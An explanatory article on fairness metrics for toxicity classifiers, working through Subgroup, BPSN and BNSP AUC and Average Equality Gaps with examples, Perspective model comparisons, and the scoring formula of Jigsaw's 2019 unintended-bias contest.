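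BPSN AUC is designed for harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". It compares them with insults that don't mention gay people, and its value falls each time a harmless sentence scores higher than an insult. Low values are typical of models with false positives, according to *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), which applied the metrics to 120 terms.

A pair in the wrong order also guarantees a mistake at every threshold. If a harmless comment about deafness scores 0.65 and an insult scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.4 or lower flags both, a threshold above 0.65 flags neither, and any threshold in between flags only the harmless comment. BPSN AUC doesn't give the error rate at any particular threshold, but a value well below 1 means that no single threshold can work for both groups.

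It is less clear from a low BPSN AUC which of the two comments has the wrong score. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which uses the three metrics to test compressed language models, explains a low BPSN AUC as the model scoring harmless comments about an identity too high. That is the usual reading, but BPSN AUC would also fall if the model scored those comments sensibly and gave very low scores to insults that don't mention the identity. It would then tend to be low for many identities at once.

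All three metrics measure only how often toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. If a model scored every harmless comment about gay people at 0.3, every other harmless comment at 0.1, and all toxic comments above 0.5, all three metrics would equal 1, the maximum. Jigsaw added a separate measure, the Average Equality Gap, for score shifts of this kind.

### Working them out by hand

For the fourteen scores at the start of the section, Subgroup AUC compares the three toxic subgroup comments with the three non-toxic ones. The lowest toxic score is 0.8 and the highest non-toxic score is 0.65, so all nine pairs are in the right order and Subgroup AUC is 1.0. BNSP AUC compares the same toxic comments with the four non-toxic background comments, none of which scores above 0.3. All twelve pairs are in the right order, so BNSP AUC is also 1.0.

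BPSN AUC compares the four toxic background comments with the three non-toxic subgroup comments:

| Toxic background comment | Against 0.65 | Against 0.5 | Against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.7 | right | right | right |
| 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| 0.4 | wrong | wrong | right |

Nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. Together, the three values show that the model can tell abuse of this group from harmless remarks about it and doesn't underrate the abuse, but scores some of the harmless remarks above insults that don't mention the group.

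An ordinary AUC on all fourteen comments would hardly show this. The seven toxic and seven non-toxic comments make 49 pairs, and the model ranks all of them correctly except 3 of the 12 that count towards BPSN AUC. The ordinary AUC is therefore 46/49, or 0.94, because the three wrong pairs are a quarter of the BPSN pairs but only 6% of the total.

On real data, this fault barely lowers the overall AUC. Civil Comments has about 1.8 million comments, of which raters marked 10,997 as mentioning gay people. Pairs of a toxic background comment and a non-toxic comment about gay people make up less than 0.5% of all toxic/non-toxic pairs. If a model ordered those pairs at random and made no other mistakes, its overall AUC would still be about 0.998.

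In code, the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```
function auc(toxic, nontoxic):
    points = 0
    for each t in toxic:
        for each n in nontoxic:
            if t > n:  points = points + 1
            if t = n:  points = points + 0.5
    return points / (size of toxic × size of nontoxic)

for each identity g:
    G_pos = scores of toxic comments that mention g
    G_neg = scores of non-toxic comments that mention g
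    D_pos = scores of toxic comments that do not mention g
    D_neg = scores of non-toxic comments that do not mention g

    subgroup_auc = auc(G_pos, G_neg)
    bpsn_auc     = auc(D_pos, G_neg)
    bnsp_auc     = auc(G_pos, D_neg)
```

For comments that mention gay people in Civil Comments, computing BPSN AUC pair by pair would take more than a billion comparisons. Standard software gets the same answer much faster by sorting the scores first.

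### Why class balance no longer matters

Each of the three metrics takes all its toxic comments from one group and all its non-toxic comments from one group. The result is a share of the pairs, so it doesn't depend on how many comments are on each side. If every toxic subgroup comment in the fourteen-comment test set appeared twice, the AUC on all the data would rise from 0.94 to 0.96 with no change in the model. BPSN AUC would stay at 0.75, since it doesn't use those comments, and Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC would stay at 1.0.

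Borkan and colleagues checked this with simulated scores. They shifted a subgroup's scores upwards by a large amount, then repeated the test with a subgroup made up mostly of toxic comments. BPSN AUC was 0.76 and BNSP AUC was 1.0 both times. This is an advantage over pinned AUC for Civil Comments, because a developer can compare the values for women and for gay people even though raters labelled comments about gay people toxic twice as often.

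The cancellation works only if the missing comments are like the ones that remain. If someone removed only the highest-scoring harmless comments that contain "gay", BPSN AUC would also go up.

Small samples also make these AUCs noisy. In the example, BPSN AUC depends on just three harmless comments about the identity, and removing the one that scored 0.65 would make it 0.88. Google's tutorial skips any identity with fewer than 100 comments to limit this noise. But if only a fifth of those 100 are toxic, the share among comments about transgender people in Civil Comments, Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC depend on about 20 toxic comments. Kallus and Zhou point out that standard methods give confidence intervals for AUCs between groups. For identities with few comments, readers need these intervals to judge whether a difference of a few hundredths is more than noise.

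### What counts as background

Jigsaw defines the background for an identity as the rest of the test data. For "gay", the background includes comments about football and taxes, as well as comments about other identities, such as Muslims, women and Black people. A comment about a gay Muslim belongs to the subgroup for both "gay" and "Muslim", but to the background for "Jewish".

As a result, a fault that affects one group can show up in another group's values, as in the "tall, average, short" simulation. If the three sets are the same size, with the same share of toxic comments, and "tall" and "average" comments have the same spread of scores, the published AUCs imply a BPSN AUC of between 0.2 and 0.3 for "short". Harmless comments with that word therefore usually outrank toxic comments without it. The published AUCs also imply a BNSP AUC of about 0.6 for "tall". Someone who looked at that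 value alone would conclude that the model fails to recognise abuse of tall people, but the cause is the inflated scores of harmless "short" comments in the background.

This effect is large with three groups of equal size. It should be much smaller in Civil Comments, because most comments don't mention any given identity and the badly affected groups are a small part of the background. The template test set falls in between. Each of its roughly fifty identity terms appears in about 2% of the sentences, but every sentence contains one of them.

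Other implementations define the background differently. Intel's *bias auc*, a ready-made version of the metrics on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, skips every text that isn't about any group when it calculates BPSN and BNSP AUC. The background for Muslims then consists only of texts about other groups. To see what difference this makes, add a second identity to the fourteen comments, with the same six scores as the first. The BPSN AUC for the first identity now depends on which toxic comments count as background:

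| Toxic comments in the background | Pairs in the right order | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that mention no identity | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| All that don't mention this identity (Jigsaw) | 18 of 21 | 0.86 |
| Only those that mention another identity (Intel) | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |

The model inflates the scores of both identities equally. Intel's version compares them only with each other, so it doesn't detect the inflation. It can show whether a model treats Muslims worse than Christians, but not whether mentioning any religion raises the score. The template set has the same limitation even with Jigsaw's definition, because every sentence in it contains an identity term. A model that raised the scores of all fifty terms by the same amount could get a perfect BPSN AUC on that set and still flag "I am deaf" on a real site.

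Missing annotations also affect the background. Jigsaw had raters label only about 450,000 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments for identity. In Google's tutorial, a comment belongs to a subgroup if at least half of its raters said it referred to that identity, and the code treats a missing label as a "no". A comment about gay people that no rater checked for identity therefore goes into the background for "gay". If the comment is toxic, the word "gay" probably raises its score further. That makes it more likely to outrank the harmless comments in the subgroup, which slightly raises BPSN AUC.

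The metrics are also used on data with other kinds of subgroups. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for hate speech detection, sorts posts by whether they mention a community, and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) compares each identity term with the rest of its data. If one model has a BPSN AUC of 0.85 on one such dataset and another model has 0.90 on a different one, we can't tell which is less biased, because the harmless comments about each group are compared with different toxic comments.

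## How are the values read together, and what did they show about Perspective?

The three AUCs don't change when harmless comments about a group score higher, as long as they still score below every toxic comment. To detect this kind of shift, Borkan and colleagues added two metrics. One compares harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments, and the other does the same for toxic comments. They used all five metrics to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which was the latest in 2019.

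### The Average Equality Gap

Take a random harmless comment that mentions an identity and a random harmless comment that doesn't. If the identity makes no difference to the scores, each of the two should come out higher half the time. The negative Average Equality Gap (AEG) measures the departure from half:

negative AEG = 1/2 − P(the background comment scores higher than the subgroup comment)

The positive AEG is the same calculation for toxic comments. Ties count as half, as they do in AUC. Both AEGs run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above 0 means that the subgroup's comments tend to score higher than the background's. "Negative" refers to the non-toxic class, not to the sign, so a negative AEG of +0.48 means that non-toxic comments about the identity nearly always score higher than other non-toxic comments.

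For the fourteen invented comments in the previous section, the three harmless subgroup comments and four harmless background comments make twelve pairs. The subgroup comment scores higher in eleven pairs and ties in one, so the negative AEG is 11.5/12 − 0.5, or 0.46. Among the toxic comments, the subgroup gets 10.5 points out of 12, and the positive AEG is 0.38. Both are well above 0, as they should be for a subgroup whose scores are all too high. The `auc` function from that section counts how often a score from its first set beats a score from its second, so it can calculate these values too:

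```
negative_aeg = auc(G_neg, D_neg) - 0.5
positive_aeg = auc(G_pos, D_pos) - 0.5
```

The four sets of comments (toxic and non-toxic, subgroup and background) form six pairs. The three AUCs use three of these pairs and the AEGs use two. Comparing the sixth pair, toxic and non-toxic background comments, gives the model's AUC on text that doesn't mention the identity.

Like AUC, an AEG depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmless comment about deafness scored 0.11 and every other harmless comment scored 0.10, the negative AEG would be 0.5, the same as if the comments about deafness scored 0.60. A high AEG therefore shows that a shift is consistent, but not how large it is.

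Borkan and colleagues also define the positive AEG as an area, and this definition has the opposite sign. For each threshold, let *x* be the share of the subgroup's toxic comments that score above it and *y* the same share for the background. Plotting *y* against *x* gives a curve, and the paper defines the positive AEG as the area between the curve and the diagonal:

positive AEG = ∫₀¹ (*y* − *x*) d*x*

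Suppose every toxic subgroup comment outscores every toxic background comment. As the threshold falls, *x* reaches 1 while *y* is still 0, so the integral is −1/2, but the probability definition gives +1/2. In general, the area under the curve is the probability that a toxic background comment outscores a toxic subgroup comment. The integral is that probability minus 1/2, which equals the probability definition with its sign reversed. The two definitions would agree if the limits of the integral were threshold values, because *x* falls from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises. But the paper describes the integral as an area, and its description of the two extreme values matches the area's sign. Its published results match the probability definition, with positive values for upward shifts. The two definitions agree for the negative AEG because the paper builds that curve from the shares of harmless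 comments below the threshold, which rise as the threshold rises.

The paper is also slightly wrong to equate an AEG of 0 with identical average scores in the two groups. If every background comment scored 0.2, while half the subgroup comments scored 0.1 and half scored 0.9, the AEG would be 0 but the subgroup's average would be 0.5. An AEG of 0 means only that a randomly chosen subgroup comment is as likely to score above a randomly chosen background comment as below it. Borkan and colleagues prove that if the model catches the same share of toxic comments in both groups at every threshold, the positive AEG is 0. But a positive AEG of 0 guarantees equal shares at only one threshold between the extremes.

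### From pattern to fault

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven ways a subgroup's scores might differ from the background's to show what the five metrics can and can't detect.

| Pattern in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift upwards | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | The identity raises scores, but rarely above those of insults |
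| Large shift upwards | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Identity-term false positives |
| Large shift upwards, mostly toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The same, since the mix of comments has no effect |
| Large shift downwards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Missed abuse of the group |
| Poor separation | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
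| Wide spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 | None detected |
| Wide spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 | Erratic scores for the group, in both directions |

The small-shift and large-shift rows show why both kinds of metric are needed. A small shift barely affects BPSN AUC and shows up only in the AEGs. But the AEGs do little to distinguish a small shift from a large one, because they rise only from 0.42 to their maximum of 0.5, while BPSN AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.76. The paper describes the small shift as leaving a perfect threshold available, which is only nearly true. With a BPSN AUC of 0.99, a few harmless subgroup comments must have scored higher than some insults.

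A shift up or down moves both AEGs in the same direction. With poor separation they have opposite signs, because the model scores the group's harmless comments too high and its toxic comments too low. In the last pattern, the scores scatter widely around the usual averages. Subgroup AUC is almost the same as with poor separation, 0.92 instead of 0.93, but the AEGs are close to 0. A developer who looked only at Subgroup AUC couldn't tell whether the model systematically pulls both kinds of comment towards the middle or scores them inconsistently.

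None of the metrics detects a wide spread in one group's scores if harmless and toxic scores don't overlap. Suppose three harmless background comments score 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, three harmless comments about Muslims score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, and all toxic comments score above 0.6. Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. When each harmless comment about Muslims is paired with each harmless background comment, it scores higher as often as it scores lower, so the negative AEG is 0. Yet a threshold of 0.3 would flag one of the harmless comments about Muslims and none of the harmless background comments. Borkan and colleagues leave it to the developer to decide whether a difference like this matters, and recommend more sensitive metrics if it does.

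They treat differences between groups in the AUCs as more serious than differences in the AEGs. If the AUCs vary, the model is probably biased in a way that causes errors. If only the AEGs vary, the bias may be too slight to put any comments in the wrong order, and for some uses it may not be a problem.

### Two versions of Perspective on template sentences

Jigsaw had built version 6 with the method of Dixon and colleagues, which adds non-toxic text containing identity terms to the training data. Borkan and colleagues tested it and version 1 on the template test set, and published values for the 20 terms on which the models did worst. These are eight of them:

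| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
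| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about some other group 57% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all 20 terms in both versions. Among sentences with the same term, version 1 could almost always separate harmless ones like "I am homosexual" from toxic ones like "I hate all homosexuals". A developer who checked only Subgroup AUC would have missed the model's well-known false positives.

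BNSP AUC was also high, and lowest for "straight", at 0.94 in version 1. The negative AEG for that word was −0.26, so the word lowered toxicity scores, and attacks on straight people were sometimes scored too low. "Lgbtq" had a similar value, −0.24, while "gay" had 0.48. "Lgbtq" and "gay" refer to overlapping groups but moved the scores in opposite directions, which is easier to explain by the contexts in which each word appears in the training data than by a general prejudice about the group.

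For "gay", version 6 greatly improved the BPSN AUC, from 0.57 to 0.84, but the negative AEG only fell from 0.48 to 0.47, so harmless "gay" sentences still outscored other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. BPSN AUC can rise even when the negative AEG doesn't change. Suppose most harmless sentences score 0.1, insults score 0.7, and "I am gay" falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The sentence now ranks below the insults, so its BPSN AUC goes from 0 to 1, but it still ranks above the other harmless sentences, so its negative AEG stays at 0.5. Borkan and colleagues conclude that version 6 reduced the upward shift, as the BPSN AUCs show, but did not remove it, as the AEGs show.

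For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the negative AEG rose between the two versions. On the template set, an AEG can only compare terms with each other, so these increases do not by themselves show that the model became more biased against the three terms. Every sentence in the background contains another identity term. When a harmless "gay" sentence scores higher than a harmless "bisexual" one, the pair raises the AEG for "gay" and lowers the AEG for "bisexual" by the same amount. Since each term appears in the same phrases, the AEGs of all fifty terms average zero for any model. If Jigsaw had lowered the scores of all harmless sentences by the same amount, no AEG would have changed. The AEG for "bisexual" could therefore have risen because scores for other terms fell.

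Another reason to be careful with the template results is that Dixon and colleagues had developed their method with this same test set and its list of terms, which gave version 6 an advantage. A fairer test needed comments that were not written for testing.

### The same two versions on real comments

Borkan and colleagues created Civil Comments partly for this test. They ran both versions on it, first on all comments and then on comments under 100 characters, and compared the identities that had more than 100 of these short comments.

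Values were lower on real comments than on the templates, and varied more between groups. The templates are very simple and, according to the paper, best for finding large faults tied to particular words. Even so, the identities with the worst values on the templates also had the worst values on real comments. Bias towards toxicity was greatest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, and smallest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

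On the templates, both AEGs for "gay" were well above 0, which indicates a shift. On real comments, the negative AEGs tended to be above 0 and the positive AEGs below 0. This looks more like the simulated case of poor separation, and Subgroup AUC was also lower. Borkan and colleagues sum up these results by saying that the model tends to score harmless comments about identity too high. That explains the negative AEGs, but not why toxic comments about identity tended to score lower than other toxic comments. One possible reason is that real attacks on a group are often less blunt than "I hate all X" and contain fewer obvious insults for the model to detect.

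Version 6 did better than version 1 on short comments for most identities and metrics. The charts show that version 1's scores for harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely with its scores for toxic ones, both about gay people and in the background. Version 6 scored the harmless comments lower, although some overlap remained. The two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths. Vasserman described the outcome as "real improvement" on synthetic data and "mixed results" on real data.

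The difference between short and long comments fits the explanation that imbalances in the training data caused the bias. Those imbalances were largest among short comments, so Jigsaw added most of its extra text there. Version 1 had also been more biased on short comments, so there was less bias to remove on long ones. But Borkan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the change on long comments was small because the treatment doesn't work on them.

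Dixon and colleagues changed only the added text in their experiment, whereas Jigsaw could have changed other things in the five updates between the two versions. The results for individual groups partly make up for this lack of control. Results didn't improve for groups such as Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text, and a general upgrade should have helped these groups too.

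### Accuracy and bias in the same number

The AUCs fall when a model treats groups differently, but also when it is bad at recognising toxicity in general. For example, a model that assigns scores at random has no bias towards any group. Its negative AEG is 0, the best possible value, but its BPSN AUC is 0.5, worse than version 1's 0.57 for "gay".

A calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the scores in each of the four sets follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and mentioning the identity raises the scores of harmless comments by two-thirds of a standard deviation. The two models in the table differ only in the distance between the average scores of toxic and harmless background comments.

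| Distance between toxic and harmless comments | AUC on background | BPSN AUC | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The second model has a much better BPSN AUC, although mentioning the identity shifts its scores by just as much as it shifts the first model's. This improvement helps the people concerned, because fewer harmless comments about them score higher than insults, but it doesn't come from a reduction in bias.

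Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, found something close to this in practice. They studied how best to train a model with a few good labels and many biased ones. Using half of Civil Comments, they kept the human labels on 5% of the comments, about 46,000. They replaced the labels on the other 95%, about 879,000, with the predictions of neural networks, which tend to exaggerate the biases in their training data. They then trained one BERT model on the human labels alone and others on both kinds of labels, some with a mechanism for telling the two kinds apart. They tested each of the models trained on both kinds with and without a final round of training on only the human labels.

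The models with the final round had the highest overall AUC, at about 94.9%, compared with 94.2% to 94.3% for the model trained only on human labels. They also had the best Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, averaged over 13 identities, and both metrics ranked the training methods in the same order as overall AUC. The negative AEG ranked the model trained only on human labels first, and that model was not trained on the biased labels. Someone who chose by BPSN AUC would have picked a model that was.

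The disagreement is minor because the AEGs were nearly identical. In every model, between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity scored higher than a harmless comment that didn't, which is an AEG of about 0.18. The differences between methods were statistically significant over five runs of each, but tiny. None of the methods reduced the shift much, although the AUC metrics made some of them look less biased. Nanda and colleagues suggest that those AUC gains may come from higher overall accuracy rather than lower bias. They also warn against generalising from one type of model, one dataset and artificial labels. When they repeated the work with slightly better artificial labels, the rankings were similar, but the final round's lead in overall AUC over the simplest way of combining the labels shrank from 0.6 percentage points to 0.1.

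This problem doesn't undermine the template results for Perspective. BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose by 0.48 while Subgroup AUC rose only from 0.98 to 1.0, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the change. The problem matters more when several values move together. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) studies a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about individual training examples. With stricter privacy, BPSN and BNSP AUC both fell for most identities. The paper interprets the lower BPSN AUC as a sign that harmless comments about an identity score too high. However, a simple upward shift in scores would leave BNSP AUC high, as in the simulations. The fall in both may be partly because the model became worse at recognising toxicity of any kind. The paper also found that an existing gap in AUC between identities widened, which is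 stronger evidence of bias.

An AEG has the opposite weakness. Adding random noise to every score would move it towards 0, because each group would then win closer to half the pairs, so the model would look fairer while becoming less accurate. A model that became more precise, giving nearly all harmless comments scores close to 0.01, could get a worse AEG from a shift in scores too small for a moderator to notice. An AEG is therefore hard to interpret without the model's AUC on the background, the one comparison of the six that the suite of bias metrics leaves out.

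A model can have a higher overall AUC than another but a lower BPSN AUC. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) tested a common way to reduce running costs, training a small model to imitate a large one's scores. Jigsaw's small model had a tenth of the large one's parameters, and its training data included 1.7 million examples meant to reduce bias. Its overall AUC on Civil Comments was slightly higher (0.974 versus 0.969), but its BPSN AUC was lower across the identities tested. "I wish I could date a gay" scored 0.158 with the large model and 0.563 with the small one, while "I wish I could date a married man" rose only from 0.019 to 0.040.

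If Jigsaw had chosen by overall AUC here, it would have picked the model with more false positives. Overall AUC on short template sentences wouldn't have shown the difference in false positives either, since the two models scored 0.994 and 0.993. When Chvasta and colleagues used similar sentences padded with random text, the large model scored 0.996 and the small one 0.949. They suspect that the small model relied more on individual words and less on context.

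### Values published since 2019

The values for versions 1 and 6 are for models that Jigsaw has since replaced. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports values for a newer Jigsaw model, a single model for many languages that processed text as raw bytes instead of words. Native speakers wrote template sentences for 12 languages, and these produced about 2 million test examples.

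Lees and colleagues describe the results as strong, with values generally above 0.7. That is a low threshold for BPSN AUC on template sentences, because the first English version scored 0.67 for "lesbian" and the sixth scored at least 0.84 for every term in its published table. For some Korean and Japanese words meaning "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.5 or less. The same fault had appeared in other languages five years after the first complaints about the English model, and Lees and colleagues acknowledge that these terms needed more work.

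These values can't show whether Perspective as a whole got better or worse after version 6, because the model and the templates were both new. Jigsaw also tested a model with 102 million parameters for identity bias, but the one it deployed for ten new languages in December 2021 had 268 million. That launch didn't change Perspective in the languages it already supported.

The 2022 evaluation used the three AUCs without the AEGs, and so did Chvasta and colleagues. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, also measures bias only with AUCs. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, by contrast, uses all five metrics. Leaving out the AEGs makes results easier to report, but it hides shifts like the one for "bisexual" in version 6. The word's negative AEG of 0.41 means that harmless sentences containing it scored higher than other harmless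 sentences about 91% of the time, even though its BPSN AUC of 0.99 suggests almost no trouble.

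## How did the Jigsaw challenge combine the metrics into one score?

Three AUCs for each of nine identities give 27 values, but Jigsaw needed one number to rank entrants in its 2019 contest to build a less biased toxicity model. The contest opened to outside developers in April on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given problem. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the task was to recognise toxicity while minimising bias around mentions of identities.

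### The comments and the nine identities

The teams worked with the Civil Comments dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw* lists 1,804,874 comments for training and 97,320 in each of two test sets. Scores on the first test set appeared on a public leaderboard during the contest. Scores on the second determined the final ranking, so a team gained nothing by tuning its model to the public scores.

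The toxicity label in Civil Comments is the share of raters who found the comment toxic. For scoring, a comment counted as toxic if that share was at least 0.5, according to a participant's notes, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. Teams could still train on the shares and submit any score from 0 to 1. Another participant's notes, *Jigsaw toxic bias reduction*, recommend training on the shares because they carry more information than a yes-or-no label.

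The nine identities were male, female, homosexual (gay or lesbian), Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Raters had also labelled others, including transgender people, but the scoring used only identities with more than 500 examples in the two test sets combined, according to Kaggle's description of the data. This excluded the noisiest AUCs, but also some of the groups in the original complaints. For example, "I am a woman who is deaf", one of the sentences Jessamyn West tried in 2017, would have counted only as a comment about women.

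### The formula

The calculation first combines the nine values of each bias AUC into one, using a power mean. If *m*ₛ is the AUC for identity *s*, then

M = ( (*m*₁⁻⁵ + *m*₂⁻⁵ + … + *m*₉⁻⁵) / 9 )^(−1/5)

The final score gives equal weight to the three power means and the overall AUC:

score = 0.25 × overall AUC
 + 0.25 × M(Subgroup AUC)
 + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUC)
 + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUC)

A power mean raises every value to some exponent, takes the average, and then reverses the exponent. With an exponent of 1, it is the ordinary average. As the exponent becomes more negative, low values count for more, and the result moves towards the lowest value in the set. Jigsaw used −5, which gives a result between the ordinary average and the lowest value.

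Suppose a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for each of eight identities and 0.80 for gay people. Raising these values to the power −5 gives 1.292 and 3.052. The average across the nine identities is (8 × 1.292 + 3.052) / 9, or 1.488, and raising that to the power −1/5 gives a combined BPSN AUC of 0.924. The ordinary average would be 0.933. A model with 0.95 for all nine identities would have a combined value of 0.95, which is 0.026 higher. Because BPSN AUC makes up a quarter of the final score, the lower value for gay people reduces that score by about 0.007.

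The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the worst identity, with the other eight still at 0.95.

| BPSN AUC of the worst identity | Ordinary average | Power mean | Loss in final score with ordinary average | Loss in final score with power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 0.70 | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
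| 0.60 | 0.911 | 0.827 | 0.010 | 0.031 |

Compared with an ordinary average, the power mean makes almost no difference to the penalty for a mild fault but triples it for a severe one. It also gives a team more reason to work on the identity with the lowest score. In the example with one identity at 0.80, raising that identity's BPSN AUC by 0.01 adds nearly three times as much to the final score as raising any other identity's by 0.01. With an ordinary average, either improvement would add the same amount, so a team might as well work on whichever was easier.

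### How much a loss of 0.007 mattered

More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Vasserman, and many of their scores were almost the same. CLIST's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019), a page from a site that collects contest results, gives the final scores of nine entrants. These are seven of them:

| Rank | Final score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.947 |
| 208 | 0.942 |
| 628 | 0.936 |
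| 1,034 | 0.934 |
| 1,528 | 0.933 |
| 1,770 | 0.930 |
| 2,111 | 0.911 |

The winner must have scored at least as high as fourth place. With the fault from the example added, the fourth-placed model would have scored 0.940 and finished between 208th and 628th.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI agents built from Kaggle contests, describes Kaggle's medal rules. In a contest with 3,000 teams, the top 16 win gold and the top 300 all win at least a bronze. With that drop, a gold medallist whose model treated one identity badly could lose the gold, and possibly any medal. The penalty looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was a strong incentive for teams near the top.

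Gaps this small could also be partly due to luck. An identity that barely passed the limit of 500 comments would have about 250 in the final test set. If 60 of those were toxic and the Subgroup AUC was 0.90, the sampling error of that AUC would be nearly 0.03 by a standard formula. An error of that size in one identity's Subgroup AUC would move the final score by about 0.0008, and the gap between 1,034th and 1,528th place was 0.001. All the teams were scored on the same comments, so much of the error would have shifted their scores in the same direction, but I still wouldn't read anything into a difference of a few ranks in the middle of the table.

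### What raised a team's score

Three-quarters of the score came from bias AUCs, but these also rise with general accuracy, so the score didn't measure fairness alone. A team that raised every AUC by 0.007 with a more accurate model, without addressing identity bias, would gain as much as a team that raised the AUC for its one low-scoring identity from 0.80 to 0.95.

Higher accuracy could also offset bias directly in the final score. Suppose one model had a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for every identity group, and another had 0.80 for gay people and 0.95 for the other groups. The two could tie if the second model's overall AUC and its other two power means were each 0.009 higher. An operator who saw only the final scores would have no reason to prefer either model, but the 27 separate values would show the lower result for gay people.

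The formula averages over identities within each type of AUC before combining the three types, so a group with low values on all three gets no extra weight. Suppose one model has values of 0.80 for gay people on all three AUCs, and another has 0.80 for gay people on BPSN AUC, for Muslims on BNSP AUC and for Black people on Subgroup AUC. If all their other values are 0.95 and their overall AUCs match, the two models get the same score.

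The score also leaves out the Average Equality Gaps, so teams gained nothing by removing a shift in a model's outputs that didn't rank any harmless comment above a toxic one. Comments about identities outside the nine affected the score only through the overall AUC and the background comments, where a few thousand comments about transgender people count for very little.

The formula was still reasonable for a contest. Jigsaw wanted models that were both accurate and less biased, and a measure of equality alone would have rewarded a model that scored comments at random. Such a model earns only about 0.5 under this formula. However, the final score is misleading if read as a measurement of bias.

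### What the leading teams did

Vasserman summarized the winning entries as using BERT models and weighting the training data by identity. The third-placed team's published code (sakami0000, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*) has set-up instructions for BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

Like the weights Zhang and colleagues later used, these weights make some comments count more during training. If a team gives a comment a weight of 3, an error on it counts three times as much as an error on a comment with a weight of 1. A weighting designed for this contest could favour harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't, since those are the two groups BPSN AUC compares.

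Pretrained models and weighting probably helped in different ways. A pretrained model such as BERT should raise all four parts of the score because it is better at telling an insult from a harmless remark in any comment. Weighting targets the comments that mention identity groups. *Jigsaw toxic bias reduction*, which trained BERT, GPT-2 and an older type of network, concluded that reducing the bias required either sample weights or a custom loss, meaning a different formula for penalizing errors.

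This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and simple rebalancing failed in Steed and colleagues' tests of a pretrained model, which seems to point the other way. Still, teams had good reason to drop a technique that did nothing for their score, so the winners' decision to keep the weights suggests that the weights helped with this metric on this data. It is harder to say how much bias the weights removed, because the final score mixes bias with accuracy.

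### Misogyny in Italian tweets

The metrics soon turned up in another contest. In 2020 EVALITA, a campaign that evaluates language technology for Italian, ran a shared task on identifying misogyny, called AMI. One part of it dealt with unintended bias, and Jigsaw itself entered. AMI EVALITA 2020's *Evaluation Metrics* gives the formula for that part, where *N* is the number of identity terms:

score = ½ × AUC on real tweets + ½ × (sum of all Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs) / *N*

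The formula as printed can't be quite what the organisers meant. A perfect system has three AUCs of 1 for every term, so the sum is 3*N* and the maximum score is 2. The bias AUCs then make up three-quarters of the total, as in Jigsaw's contest. Dividing by 3*N* would give a maximum of 1 and make the two halves equal, as the fractions in front of them suggest. The choice of divisor could change the ranking of a system that is accurate on tweets but biased on the identity terms.

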